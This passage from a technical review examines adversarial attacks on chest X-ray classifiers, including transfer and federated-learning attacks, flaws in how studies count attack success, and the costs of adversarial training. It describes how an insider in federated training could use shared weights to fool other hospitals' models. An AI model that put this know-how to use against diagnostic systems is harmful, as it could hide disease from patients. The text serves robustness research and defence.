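Patterns designed to produce "normal" made Inception-v3 label 97.6% of X-rays normal, compared with 55.7% for a random pattern. Since half of the test images were normal, the model must have missed about 95% of the pneumonia cases. Patterns designed to produce "pneumonia" had a weaker effect. The model labelled 60.0% of images pneumonia, compared with 45.0% for a random pattern.

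Pre-training made this attack easier. When Minagi and colleagues trained Inception-v3 from random weights instead, the pattern calculated from photographs changed only 22.2% of the model's answers, even at twice the perturbation size. The model's accuracy on unaltered images was 97.8%, about the same as with pre-training, though training took six times as many passes through the data. A pattern calculated from real X-rays still changed 45.9% of its answers.

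An attacker who uses photographs instead of patient data still needs the target model's gradients, as Minagi and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that an attacker could estimate a private model's weights because developers often start from the same public networks, but they did not test this.

A surrogate with a different architecture would be a poor substitute for the target model. In the 2021 study by Hirano and colleagues, universal patterns calculated on Inception-v3 changed only about 10% of other architectures' predictions on chest X-rays, and the targeted patterns worked no better on them than chance. The patterns are called universal because each works across many images, which does not imply that it works across models.

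### Hospitals that train a model together

Some attackers don't have to guess the target's design or weights. In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without exchanging patient images. A server sends the current weights to each hospital, which trains the model on its own images and returns the updated weights. The server then averages them:

w = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_N w_N

Here wᵢ are the weights from hospital i, and pᵢ is usually its share of the training images. After many rounds, every participant has a copy of the shared model. If all the hospitals use it unchanged, anyone with access to the weights at one hospital can launch a white-box attack on the others. If each hospital adapts the model to its own patients, the attacker still has a surrogate with the same design and nearly the same weights.

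In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) simulated three hospitals that trained models on brain MRI scans and lymph node tissue. The attacking hospital trained honestly and altered images only after training finished, so a check for suspicious weight updates would not have caught it.

An attacker can test images on its own copy and use only those that fool that copy. Depending on the dataset, 75% to 84% of the PGD images selected this way also fooled the other hospitals' models, as did 82% to 91% of the FGSM images. Without this selection, 40-step PGD changed 33% to 82% of the answers. The models were fairly weak, with 62% to 84% accuracy on unaltered images, so many of their answers may have been easy to change.

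A participant also sees the shared model change during training. In a follow-up, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) updated a perturbation on the shared model in each of the last ten rounds, then started the final attack from the result. One further PGD step changed 64% of answers on one MRI task, compared with 33% for ordinary 40-step PGD. On the tissue images, the figures were 91% and 82%.

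The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the earlier rounds. The budget was 0.05, but each PGD step was 0.001, so 40 steps could move a pixel at most 0.04 from its random starting point. Ordinary PGD therefore could not always reach the limit in the most damaging direction, while the perturbation from the earlier rounds may have started much closer to that limit. Larger steps for ordinary PGD would have made the test fairer.

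More recent work extends the same threat to other models. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) attacked federated models based on CLIP, a public model trained on pairs of images and text. They report severe losses of accuracy on tissue images and CT scans, especially under multi-step attacks. The hospitals kept CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into numbers, frozen during training, so an outsider could download the same encoder without joining the federated network. Outside medicine, *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) theoretically analyzes attacks by a participant on finished models.

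The medical experiments did not include chest X-rays, so their success rates may not apply to chest X-ray models. The basic risk still applies, because a participant in federated training has the weights needed for a white-box attack.

### Foundation models and commercial products

A foundation model is a large network, trained on a broad collection of images, that developers adapt to many tasks. If several companies build X-ray products on the same public model, an attacker could use that model to make a surrogate. Bortsova's results with ImageNet pre-training suggest that attacks might transfer well, even between products with different final layers or training data. No published study appears to have tested this transfer on chest X-ray foundation models.

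In 2026, Curl and colleagues used CheXpert images to test whether attacks built on a surrogate model transfer to a different target model. The average success rate was 52.8% when both models were convolutional networks and 100% when both were vision transformers. But the team used networks trained on ImageNet "without fine-tuning", so none of them had learned to diagnose chest X-rays.

The success rate in that study counts every image that a model gets wrong after the attack. A network that has never learned the 14 CheXpert findings would get many images wrong even without an attack, so the 100% figure is poor evidence that attacks on real X-ray transformers always transfer. Counting such errors could also explain why, across all four datasets, black-box success between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% when the perturbation budget increased sixteenfold.

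In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) attacked seven chest X-ray models without their weights. They changed the clinical findings in a patient's report, for example by leaving one out, and had an image generator produce a new X-ray from the altered text. The method in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* is a white-box attack because it uses the target's gradients.

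Rafferty and colleagues found that models which resisted ordinary attacks did much worse on these generated X-rays. However, an X-ray generated from a report that mentions no mass may show no mass. A model that reports no mass would then be right about the new image, even though its answer doesn't match the patient's original label. The test may be useful for studying missed findings, but it doesn't measure whether a small perturbation transfers to another model.

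There also appears to be no published transfer test on a commercial chest X-ray product. Companies may have run their own tests without releasing the results. Bortsova and colleagues advise against publicly disclosing the test procedure when a company or outside organisation evaluates a closed system.

The closest published comparison to an attack on a product is Bortsova's test in which the attacker's model had a different design from the target and was trained on different patients. That attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.75 to 0.65. A product could be more vulnerable if it was built on public pre-trained weights, or less vulnerable if it was trained on very different private data. A customer could also submit images repeatedly and adjust the attack based on the product's outputs, which Bortsova's attacker was not allowed to do.

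## How the way of counting success changes the result

Suppose a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a pneumothorax, and classifies all 1,000 correctly. An attack then reverses 90% of its answers for X-rays with a pneumothorax and 90% for those without. The model now misses 45 of the 50 pneumothoraces and reports a pneumothorax in 855 of the 950 patients who have none. The attack's success rate is 90%, but this figure combines two different harms, and 95% of the successes are false alarms.

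Two attacks can have the same success rate but very different effects on patients, and an attack that hides every case of the disease can have a low success rate.

| Attack on the perfect model | Missed pneumothoraces | False alarms | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 90% of the answers in each group | 45 | 855 | 90% |
| Changes only healthy images | 0 | 900 | 90% |
| Hides every pneumothorax and changes nothing else | 50 | 0 | 5% |

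Researchers disagree about which harm is worse. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, worry most about attacks that push a model towards a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a malignant tumour benign. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, worry more about false alarms, because they could overwhelm triage in Nigerian primary health centres. In the first attack in the table, the model flags 860 patients, of whom 5 have a pneumothorax, and clears 140, of whom 45 have one. If flagged patients were seen first, 45 of the 50 patients with a pneumothorax would have to wait behind them.

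Gabriel and Yusuf attacked a DenseNet-121 that sorts X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They used 50 test images from each class and a single-step attack with ε = 0.021. That ε equals 5.4 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, but about 1.2 if the attack worked on the rescaled values that the network receives. Overall accuracy fell from 89.3% to 61.3%.

The results for each diagnosis are more informative. The number of healthy patients that the model called ill rose from 11 to 29 out of 50. The model also misread 14 of the 50 COVID-19 images, all of which it had classified correctly before the attack, but called 13 pneumonia and only one normal. The attack therefore mostly caused false alarms and confusion between two lung diseases. Since the attack was untargeted, the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could make COVID-19 patients look healthy.

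### Errors from before the attack

Suppose a model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 images before an attack. If the attack reverses 90% of the 700 correct answers and fixes none of the mistakes, it causes 630 new errors and leaves the model wrong on 930 images. The success rate could be 90% (new errors among the images the model first got right), 63% (new errors among all images) or 93% (all errors among all images).

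| What counts as the success rate | Attack does nothing | Attack reverses 10% of correct answers | Attack reverses 90% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New errors as a share of images correct before the attack | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| New errors as a share of all images | 0% | 7% | 63% |
| All errors as a share of all images | 30% | 37% | 93% |

If a model misclassifies 30% of its inputs without any attack, counting all errors gives an attack that does nothing a success rate of 30%. For this reason, *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process sound and video, excludes images and clips that the model already got wrong. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also excludes such inputs. But *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) defines the success rate of an untargeted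 attack as the share of all inputs that the model misclassifies.

Readers can convert one rate into the other if they know the accuracy on clean images. Let a be that accuracy, s the success rate among originally correct images, and S the share of all images that are wrong after the attack. If the attack repairs no mistakes,

S = 1 − a(1 − s)

Suppose a model classifies 70% of images correctly before an attack (a = 0.7), and the attack makes it misclassify 90% of those (s = 0.9). If the images it already got wrong also count as successes, the success rate S is 93%. Readers can't calculate s from S without knowing a, because an S of 93% could come from a good model that the attack caused to fail on most images or from a model that misclassified 93% of images before the attack.

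Some studies count every changed answer as a success, as Hirano and colleagues did with their fooling rate. If the model makes many mistakes, some of these successes may be corrections. For example, if a model misclassified 300 of 1,000 images, an attack that corrected 100 of them and changed no other answers would have a fooling rate of 10%, even though it made the model's answers more accurate.

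### A test with 18 findings

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers, published from 2018 to 2021, on attacks against chest X-ray models. Every paper used a single chest X-ray dataset. Nine tested only models with two possible answers, nine tested only one network design, and five included an attacker without full access to the target model. For only one of the 16 do they list a confusion matrix, which is a table showing which diagnoses the model mistook for which.

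They argue that two-class tests make models look more robust than they are, because a multi-label classifier is easier to attack. The multi-class results of Ma and colleagues fit this argument, although the review mistakenly describes them as if more classes had made the attacks harder.

For their own experiment, Ghamizi and colleagues used seven ready-made networks from *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open-source library of chest X-ray datasets and models. Six were DenseNet-121 networks, trained on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC-CXR, images from the RSNA pneumonia challenge, or a combination of datasets. The seventh was a ResNet-50 trained on the combination. Each network has 18 outputs, one per finding. They attacked 5,120 random images from each of three datasets, mainly using PGD with 25 steps and ε = 1/255, presumably one grey level.

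Since an X-ray can show several diseases and experts may disagree about them, the team replaced ordinary accuracy with k-accuracy:

k-accuracy = (findings that appear in both top-k lists) / k

K-robust accuracy is based on comparing the k findings the model scores highest for each attacked image with the k highest-ranked true labels. If the model's top three are effusion, infiltration and atelectasis, and the true top three are effusion, atelectasis and mass, two findings match and the image's score is 2/3. The k-robust accuracy is the average of these scores over the attacked images.

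On ChestX-ray14 images, the model trained on that dataset had a top-1 robust accuracy of 13.78%, while the CheXpert-trained model had 1.62%. Ghamizi and colleagues describe the ChestX-ray14 model as ten times more robust and say that earlier reports of a 100% success rate for PGD are far from true. When measured by top-3 robust accuracy, the PadChest-trained model did best under white-box attack, at 34.94%.

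### Was the better model really more robust?

The paper does not support that comparison because it does not give top-1 accuracy on the same images without an attack. It reports only that every model had an average AUC above 0.79.

An AUC can't substitute for top-1 accuracy, because it compares different patients' scores for the same finding, while top-1 accuracy compares different findings' scores for the same patient. If a model added 5 to its raw score for infiltration on every image, no AUC would change, but infiltration would nearly always be the top-ranked finding.

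If the ChestX-ray14 model scored 16% on clean images, it kept 86% of its correct answers under attack. If it scored 60%, it kept only 23%. The CheXpert model would have lost few of its correct answers if it scored 2% on clean images, but most of them if it scored 10%. The tenfold difference between the models might have existed before the attacks.

Part of it probably did. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, list the labels in each dataset. CheXpert lacks 7 of the 14 findings in ChestX-ray14, including infiltration, nodule and mass. Those seven account for about half of all positive labels in ChestX-ray14, by Wang and colleagues' counts. A model trained on CheXpert has never learned to recognise them, so it would often fail to name the right finding on a clean image.

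A model may do worse on images from another hospital, even for findings that two datasets share. Cohen and colleagues reported that some findings, such as an enlarged heart, transferred well between datasets. For infiltration, models trained on ChestX-ray14 or PadChest ranked the other dataset's images in roughly the reverse order. They attribute much of the problem to differences in what the labels mean. When other readers relabelled ChestX-ray14 images for pneumonia, their labels agreed poorly with the original ones, with an F1 score of 10%. F1 combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases that are labelled positive.

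The definition of k-accuracy also allows true labels to tie for first place. Each label is either 0 or 1, so an image with two findings has two labels tied for first, and an image with none has all 18 tied. The program must then break the tie by some arbitrary rule, such as the order of the list. Only images with exactly one finding have a clear top label, and from Wang's counts these make up about 29% of ChestX-ray14. Another 54% have no finding. *Enhancing Network Initialization for Medical AI Models Using Large-Scale, Unlabeled Natural Images* (2023) reports that images without findings make up 10.8% of CheXpert and 32.7% of PadChest, so top-1 scores on the three datasets are not directly comparable.

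The results for the RSNA-trained model suggest that this problem affected the scores. According to *TorchXRayVision*, the RSNA data has labels for only pneumonia and lung opacity. ChestX-ray14 has no lung opacity label, and only 1.2% of its images have a pneumonia label. On a random sample, the RSNA model could therefore name the top finding correctly on at most about 1.2% of images. Leaving out all the images without findings would raise this limit to only 2.6%. The model's reported top-1 accuracy under attack was 8.09%, so most of its correct answers must come from ties or from outputs that it never learned to use.

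### Attacks that barely depend on the target

In Ghamizi's results on ChestX-ray14 images, attacks transferred from another model were often almost as effective as white-box attacks, which should do more damage. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack. The transfer column gives the range over the five other DenseNets.

| Target trained on | Top-1, white-box | Top-1, transfer | Top-3, white-box | Top-3, transfer |
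|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78% | 15.66% to 15.81% | 21.41% | 21.59% to 21.75% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31% to 1.38% | 6.28% | 6.09% to 6.41% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00% to 9.97% | 34.94% | 34.88% to 35.41% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16% | 8.00% to 8.47% | 27.94% | 27.00% to 27.47% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09% to 7.28% | 21.16% | 26.06% to 27.62% |
| Combination | 4.78% | 2.25% to 2.53% | 32.12% | 36.12% to 36.78% |

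The combination model's top-1 answer was correct about twice as often under the white-box attack as under any transfer attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, treats such a result as a warning that the white-box attack may not be working properly.

If most of the errors were there before the attack, that would explain why it hardly mattered which model the attacker used. The pixel scale could also explain it. The library's models expect pixels from −1024 to 1024. If the team added 1/255 in those units, the change was about a two-thousandth of a grey level, too small to have much effect. The paper doesn't state the scale, but larger budgets lowered top-3 accuracy sharply, which suggests the changes were bigger than that.

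Top-3 accuracy fell from 34.56% at 0.5/255 to 13% at 4/255. This is the best evidence in the paper that the attack worked, because it compares the same measure at two budgets. In the wider test of budgets, however, top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. A well-designed attack can't do worse with a larger budget, because every perturbation that fits within 0.5/255 also fits within 4/255.

Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. But they varied the number of steps only at 0.5/255, where 5 steps did about as well as 50, so they did not test this explanation at the budgets where the problem appeared. PGD may also have been optimizing something other than the measure of success. Raising the total loss over all findings doesn't necessarily move the top true label out of first place, especially when the program chose that label arbitrarily.

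Another of their attacks shows that the 13.78% figure overstates the ChestX-ray14 model's robustness. When they aimed PGD at unlikely combinations of diseases, the model's top-1 accuracy fell to 2.69%. Assuming the budget was the same, the model's robust accuracy at that budget is at most 2.69%. The earlier reports of near-total success also measured errors on yes-or-no questions rather than top-1 accuracy, so they don't contradict these results.

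### Scoring the danger of a wrong answer

That second attack was part of an attempt to measure how serious an error is. Ghamizi and colleagues distinguish a missed disease from a misinterpretation, and argue that confusing two diseases matters less if they often occur together or need similar treatment. They used ChestX-ray14 to build a matrix C, in which a high value means two findings rarely appear on the same image. Infiltration and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) often occur together, so their value is low, while the value for infiltration and pneumothorax is high.

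The attack takes the model's most probable finding, y*, and pushes the outputs towards C(y*), the row of values for that finding:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), C(y*))) )

The minus sign makes the loss fall instead of rise, because the attacker now wants the outputs to match a target. The risk score multiplies each output by its value in that row and combines the products:

risk = f(x*) · C(y*)

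Here x* is the attacked image. For example, suppose that y* is infiltration and the row holds 0.1 for atelectasis and 0.8 for pneumothorax. If the attacked model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, atelectasis adds 0.06 to the score and pneumothorax adds 0.16, so pneumothorax contributes more despite its lower probability.

The team tried three loss functions. With cross-entropy, each of four measures favoured a different model.

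| Measure after the attack | Best model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 robust accuracy | Combination | 3.00% |
| Top-3 robust accuracy | PadChest | 16.50% |
| Mean squared error | RSNA | 0.01 |
| Risk score | ChestX-ray14 | 0.17 |

The RSNA model had the smallest mean squared error but zero top-1 and top-3 accuracy. These results support the paper's main argument that the measure affects which model looks most robust, but not its claim that mixing datasets makes models less robust, because the combination model came first on one measure and the paper gives no clean results for the others.

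The risk score is a poor measure of clinical harm. If an attack pushed every output to zero, the model would miss every disease, but the risk score would also be zero. Rare combinations of findings aren't always the most dangerous, because a doctor may be more likely to question a report that lists two findings that seldom occur together. Two diseases can also be related but rarely occur together because one of them is rare. ChestX-ray14 has only 227 images with a hernia, so a count that didn't correct for this would treat hernia as unlikely to occur with any other disease.

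A score based on treatment would come closer to the team's stated aim. It would need doctors to judge how much harm would come from mistaking each finding for every other, with "no finding" included as a possible answer.

### A flat curve from 3,500 tests

Curl and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the attack success rate hardly changed when the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 32/255. They ran seven attacks on seven networks with images from four medical datasets.

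| Networks | White-box success | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1% to 94.1% | 75.5% to 79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5% to 100% | 91.4% to 92.8% |

The ranges cover all five budgets. Across all 3,500 combinations, the success rate also had almost no correlation with the L2 norm (0.03) or SSIM (−0.11). Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success depends little on how large or visible the perturbation is.

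Curl's networks were trained only on ImageNet photographs, and the success rate includes any errors they made before the attack. The paper doesn't report accuracy on clean images, but random guessing would be wrong about 89% of the time on the nine tissue types, 86% on the seven skin conditions and 80% on the five grades of retinal disease.

An invented example shows how such errors could flatten the curve. If a model is wrong on 750 of 1,000 images before the attack, and the attack adds 5 errors at the smallest budget and 40 at the largest, the success rate over all images rises from 75.5% to 79.0%, the same as the published figures for the convolutional networks. Among the 250 images the model first classified correctly, success rises eightfold, from 2% to 16%. If the model had been wrong on only 100 images before the attack, the same published figures would mean a rise from 73% to 77%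 among the images it first classified correctly. Readers can't tell these cases apart without the clean accuracy.

The white-box curves also have a simpler explanation. Undefended networks often fail at perturbations well under 2 grey levels, so the smallest budget may already have fooled nearly every image that an attack could fool. This explains the black-box results less easily, because transfer attacks usually do more damage with a larger budget, as Bortsova's PGD attacks did.

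In Curl's black-box tests, six of the seven attacks, ranging from one-step FGSM to methods designed to improve transfer, had almost the same success rate (80.5% to 81.4%). This would make sense if the models made most of these errors even without an attack.

The exception was an ensemble attack, which combined the gradients of several networks and reached a success rate of 92.3%. Curl and colleagues write that it used all the surrogate models of one family, and the same networks also served as targets. The attack therefore seems to have used the target's own gradients, which would make it a white-box attack. That would explain why its success rate was only 1.1 percentage points higher in the tests the paper labels white-box.

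An image in CheXpert can have several of 14 findings, and the paper doesn't explain when such an image counts as misclassified. If all 14 answers must be right, a model that is right 95% of the time on each finding, independently of the others, classifies only 49% of images correctly (0.95¹⁴). An attack that did nothing would then have a success rate of 51%.

Curl and colleagues are right that a success rate alone can't describe the danger of an attack, since it leaves out how much the image changed. But their data can't show that a larger perturbation doesn't help an attacker. Gabriel and Yusuf, who did train their network on X-rays, began their curve at ε = 0. Accuracy fell from 89.3% on clean images to 62.0% at ε = 0.021, 43.3% at 0.15 and 34.7% at 0.3, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The small rise to 64.0% at 0.043 is a difference of only three images.

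### What to report with a success rate

The three most relevant tests differ in how much they let a reader check.

| Information | Ghamizi and colleagues | Curl and colleagues | Gabriel and Yusuf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result in the same measure | No | No | Yes |
| Missed disease and false alarms shown separately | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks with several steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of a larger budget | Top-3 accuracy falls, top-1 rises | Almost none | Accuracy mostly falls |

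A report should first give the model's results on the same images without an attack, using the same measure and threshold. The curve of attack success against perturbation budget should start at ε = 0, where success among originally correct images is zero by definition. The report should also state the pixel scale for each budget so that readers can convert the budget to grey levels.

For every finding, the report should give how many true cases the model detected and missed, and how many healthy patients it cleared and falsely flagged, before and after the attack. Readers can then calculate any success rate they want and apply the error rates to a hospital with a different mix of patients. The counts also show how precise the rates are. In the opening example, 45 missed cases out of 50 and 855 false alarms out of 950 are both rates of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to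 96% for the first and 88% to 92% for the second.

With a multi-label classifier, researchers have to state whether success means changing one chosen finding, changing any finding or making the whole list wrong. For an attack meant to hide a pneumothorax, they should also report what happened to the other findings. If they rank the findings, they need a rule for images that show no disease or several diseases, and they should leave out findings the model never learned.

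The report must also state what the attacker knows and wants, and give the number of steps, the step size and the number of random starts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether success still rises. It also recommends checking that attacks with many steps beat single-step ones, white-box attacks beat transfer attacks, and computed perturbations beat random noise of the same size. If any of these checks fails, the attack may be faulty and the model may be less robust than it looks.

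When researchers run several attacks, they should also count the images on which at least one attack succeeds. Two attacks might each succeed on 60% of the images, but together they could succeed on anything from 60% to 100%, depending on how much the two sets of images overlap. An attacker with access to the model can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works, so the combined success rate describes the threat.

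## Adversarial training on chest X-rays and what it costs

Developers can make a classifier harder to fool by attacking it during training, a method called adversarial training. Dong and colleagues report that it has received more attention than any other defence for medical images. It helps against small perturbations, but it slows training and can make the model less accurate on ordinary X-rays.

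### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within ε:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the average is over the training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the first section, and PGD is the usual way to approximate it.

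At each training step, the program takes a small batch of images and runs PGD on them using the model's current weights. It keeps the original labels and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the old ones may no longer fool the model after its weights change.

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because, with ten PGD steps, each training step needs about eleven passes through the network and back instead of one. Dong and colleagues measured 65 seconds per round of adversarial training on skin images, compared with 17 seconds for ordinary training. For a network that outlines the lungs on chest X-rays, a round took 155 seconds instead of 14.

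### What the training budget gives up

There is no particular reason to expect a model trained this way to resist changes larger than the ε used in training. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that raising ε too far makes the model inaccurate, though too small an ε leaves it fragile.

The cost is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. Suppose that a certain pixel is, on average, d grey levels brighter in patients with a nodule than in healthy ones, and that the threshold lies halfway between the two groups. If the model gives this pixel a weight w, the pixel moves an average patient's score w × d/2 to the correct side of the threshold. An attacker can move it back by w × ε, which leaves

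w × (d/2 − ε)

This is positive only if d is greater than 2ε. With a budget of 4 grey levels, adversarial training therefore pushes the model to ignore any pixel that differs by less than 8 levels between sick and healthy patients. A 1 cm nodule has an estimated contrast of 4 to 8 levels (see the second section), so the model would lose the contrast it needs to detect one. An enlarged heart replaces dark lung with a bright shadow, which is a much bigger difference, so the model could still learn to recognise it.

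The same limit applies to deep networks, even though they are not linear, as the nodule example in the second section shows. The accuracy lost to adversarial training at a given perturbation budget should therefore depend on which findings the model has to detect.

### Clean and attacked scores

Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert to predict six labels: no finding, partial lung collapse, enlarged heart, consolidation, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. They generated adversarial examples with ten PGD steps and gave clean images 60% of the weight in the loss. The table compares their results with those of Xu and colleagues on ChestX-ray14 and Yang and colleagues on COVID-19 images.

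| Study and measure | Attack budget (grey levels) | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, AUC | 4 | 0.878 | 0.876 | Not tabulated | 0.807 |
| Xu and colleagues, accuracy | 4 | 86.5% | Not reported | 45.0% | 81.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, accuracy | 5.1 | 97.0% | 96.2% | 64.6% | 95.0% |

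The grey-level figures are correct only if ε applies to pixel values from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues also rescaled their images using the average and spread of ImageNet photographs. If they applied ε after that step, it allowed a change of only about 0.9 grey levels.

Rao's adversarially trained model performed almost as well on clean images as an undefended one, and kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86 under five kinds of white-box attack. However, the findings it covered did not include nodules or pneumothorax, which are often much fainter than an enlarged heart or a large collection of fluid. The AUC also dropped sharply when Rao and colleagues raised the attack budget above the one used in training. They tabulated attacks on the undefended model only at ε = 0.3, or 76.5 grey levels, so we can't tell from those figures how much adversarial training helped at 4 grey levels.

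Rao's single-step FGSM results are a mild warning sign, because an attack with full access to the defended model should lower the AUC at least as much as one transferred from another model. FGSM left an AUC of 0.858 when computed on the defended model, but 0.840 when transferred from an undefended ResNet-50. The multi-step PGD attack showed the expected pattern, with 0.807 for the white-box version and about 0.85 for the transferred ones, so its figures are more trustworthy.

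The results of the benchmark by Dong and colleagues are much less encouraging. They trained a ResNet-18 on 8,000 images from ChestX-ray14, with all 14 findings, and attacked it with PGD. The table shows the AUC.

| Attack budget (grey levels) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 4 levels | Adversarial training at 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
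| 2 | 0.157 | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| 4 | 0.140 | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 0.117 | 0.304 | 0.355 |

Adversarial training helped at every budget, but neither model withstood attacks at the budget it was trained on. The model trained at 4 grey levels performed close to chance when attacked at 4. The model trained at 8 had an AUC of 0.355 when attacked at 8, so the attack still reversed part of its ranking. That model kept about 80% of its advantage over chance against a change of one grey level, and about 14% against a change of 4.

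Under attacks of the same nominal size, Rao's model kept an AUC of 0.81 and Dong's kept 0.52. Dong's model was trained on far fewer images than CheXpert contains, had fewer layers, and covered a list of findings that includes nodules, masses and pneumothorax. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has varied them one at a time at this perturbation size.

In Dong's test, AUC on clean images rose from 0.710 to 0.736 after adversarial training at 4 levels. Dong and colleagues suggest that small perturbations act as extra training data because chest X-rays all share the same basic anatomy. Chance may also have contributed, since only 2,000 of the 10,000 sampled images were used for testing. At the full dataset's rate, only about four of those would show a hernia.

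On other medical images, adversarial training clearly lowered clean accuracy, from 60.0% to 52.0% on three types of skin lesion and from 50.0% to 46.7% on four grades of retinal disease. Under AutoAttack at 8 grey levels, the adversarially trained models had accuracies of 20.9% and 28.3%, respectively, while the undefended models had almost none. AutoAttack lowered accuracy only slightly more than PGD did on these images, so PGD probably missed few errors. Dong and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for chest X-rays.

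One variant of adversarial training produced a model with little accuracy to lose when separating healthy from diseased retinas. The model was 55.0% accurate on clean images, where guessing would get about half right and ordinary training reached 71.3%. Its accuracy therefore looked unusually stable under PGD at 8 levels, where it fell only to 49.2%.

Adversarial training worked much better for outlining the lungs. Dong and colleagues measured this with the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the correct one. Adversarial training lowered the score on clean chest X-rays only from 0.988 to 0.981. Under an attack of 8 grey levels, the score was 0.350 with ordinary training and 0.887 with adversarial training. This fits the linear calculation, because the border between dark lung and bright chest wall has much higher contrast than most signs of disease.

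### Defences tested on weak attacks

Xu and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a single perturbation budget. Their method, multi-perturbations adversarial training, draws a new budget ε between 0.01 and 0.04 for each batch, runs one to five PGD steps, and leaves about half of the batches unaltered. Accuracy under attack on chest X-rays was 83.9%, compared with 81.6% for fixed-budget adversarial training.

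The attack in this test used only four PGD steps, fewer than the training sometimes used. Dong and colleagues ran Xu's method in their benchmark with a 20-step attack, and it did no better than ordinary PGD training. When both methods were trained at 8 grey levels and attacked at 4, the AUC was 0.528 for Xu's method and 0.531 for PGD training.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for this task. Only about 5% of the possible labels in ChestX-ray14 are positive, by Wang's counts. If Xu and colleagues counted each yes-or-no answer separately, a model that never reported disease would score about 95%. They give an AUC of 0.308 for the undefended model under attack but none for the defended one, so the defended model could have lost sensitivity despite the 83.9% accuracy.

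Another of their results makes this possibility worth checking. They blurred, rotated, brightened and otherwise altered test images in small stages and counted how often the model's answer changed from one stage to the next. For chest X-rays, the rate of changed answers fell from 38.1% to 0.3% after their training. A robust model would have a low rate, but so would a model that gave nearly the same answers for every patient. The missing clean accuracy would help distinguish the two.

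Results also varied widely between image types. On retinal photographs, fixed-budget adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack from 0% to only 25.0%, and Xu's best method reached 34.0%. The undefended model had scored 89.0% on clean images.

Yang and colleagues used FGSM both to train their six COVID-19 models and to test them. Their best model rose from 64.6% to 95.0% on attacked images and lost less than one percentage point on clean ones. FGSM is the weakest attack, so this may not be the best result in the table, although it looks like it.

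A network trained on single-step attacks can learn to defeat them without becoming robust. Its loss may curve so sharply near each image that the gradient at the original image is little help to the attacker. PGD can still find a successful attack because it recomputes the gradient after each step.

FGSM training can also mislead because FGSM uses the true label to calculate the perturbation. The perturbation can therefore carry information about the correct answer, and a network trained on many such perturbations may learn to use it. After training, one of Yang's models, a VGG19, was slightly more accurate on attacked images (92.7%) than on clean ones (92.4%). The difference is within the margin of error. Testing the models with PGD would show whether they had learned to resist attacks in general or only FGSM.

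### Separate normalisation for attacked images

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the loss of accuracy by changing the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the numbers inside a network using their average and spread, then apply a scale and shift learned in training. Clean and attacked images produce different averages and spreads, so a layer shared by both uses values that fit neither exactly.

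Han and colleagues gave the network two sets of these layers, one for each kind of image. All the other weights are shared. The training objective is

minimise L(θ′, γ; x, y) + max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ′, γ′; x + δ, y)

where θ′ stands for the shared weights, γ for the normalisation settings for clean images and γ′ for those for attacked images.

They trained a ResNet-50 on 191,027 frontal X-rays from CheXpert, using ten PGD steps and a perturbation limit of ε = 0.005 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.3 grey levels. That limit is less than a third of Rao's, so a small loss of accuracy is less surprising.

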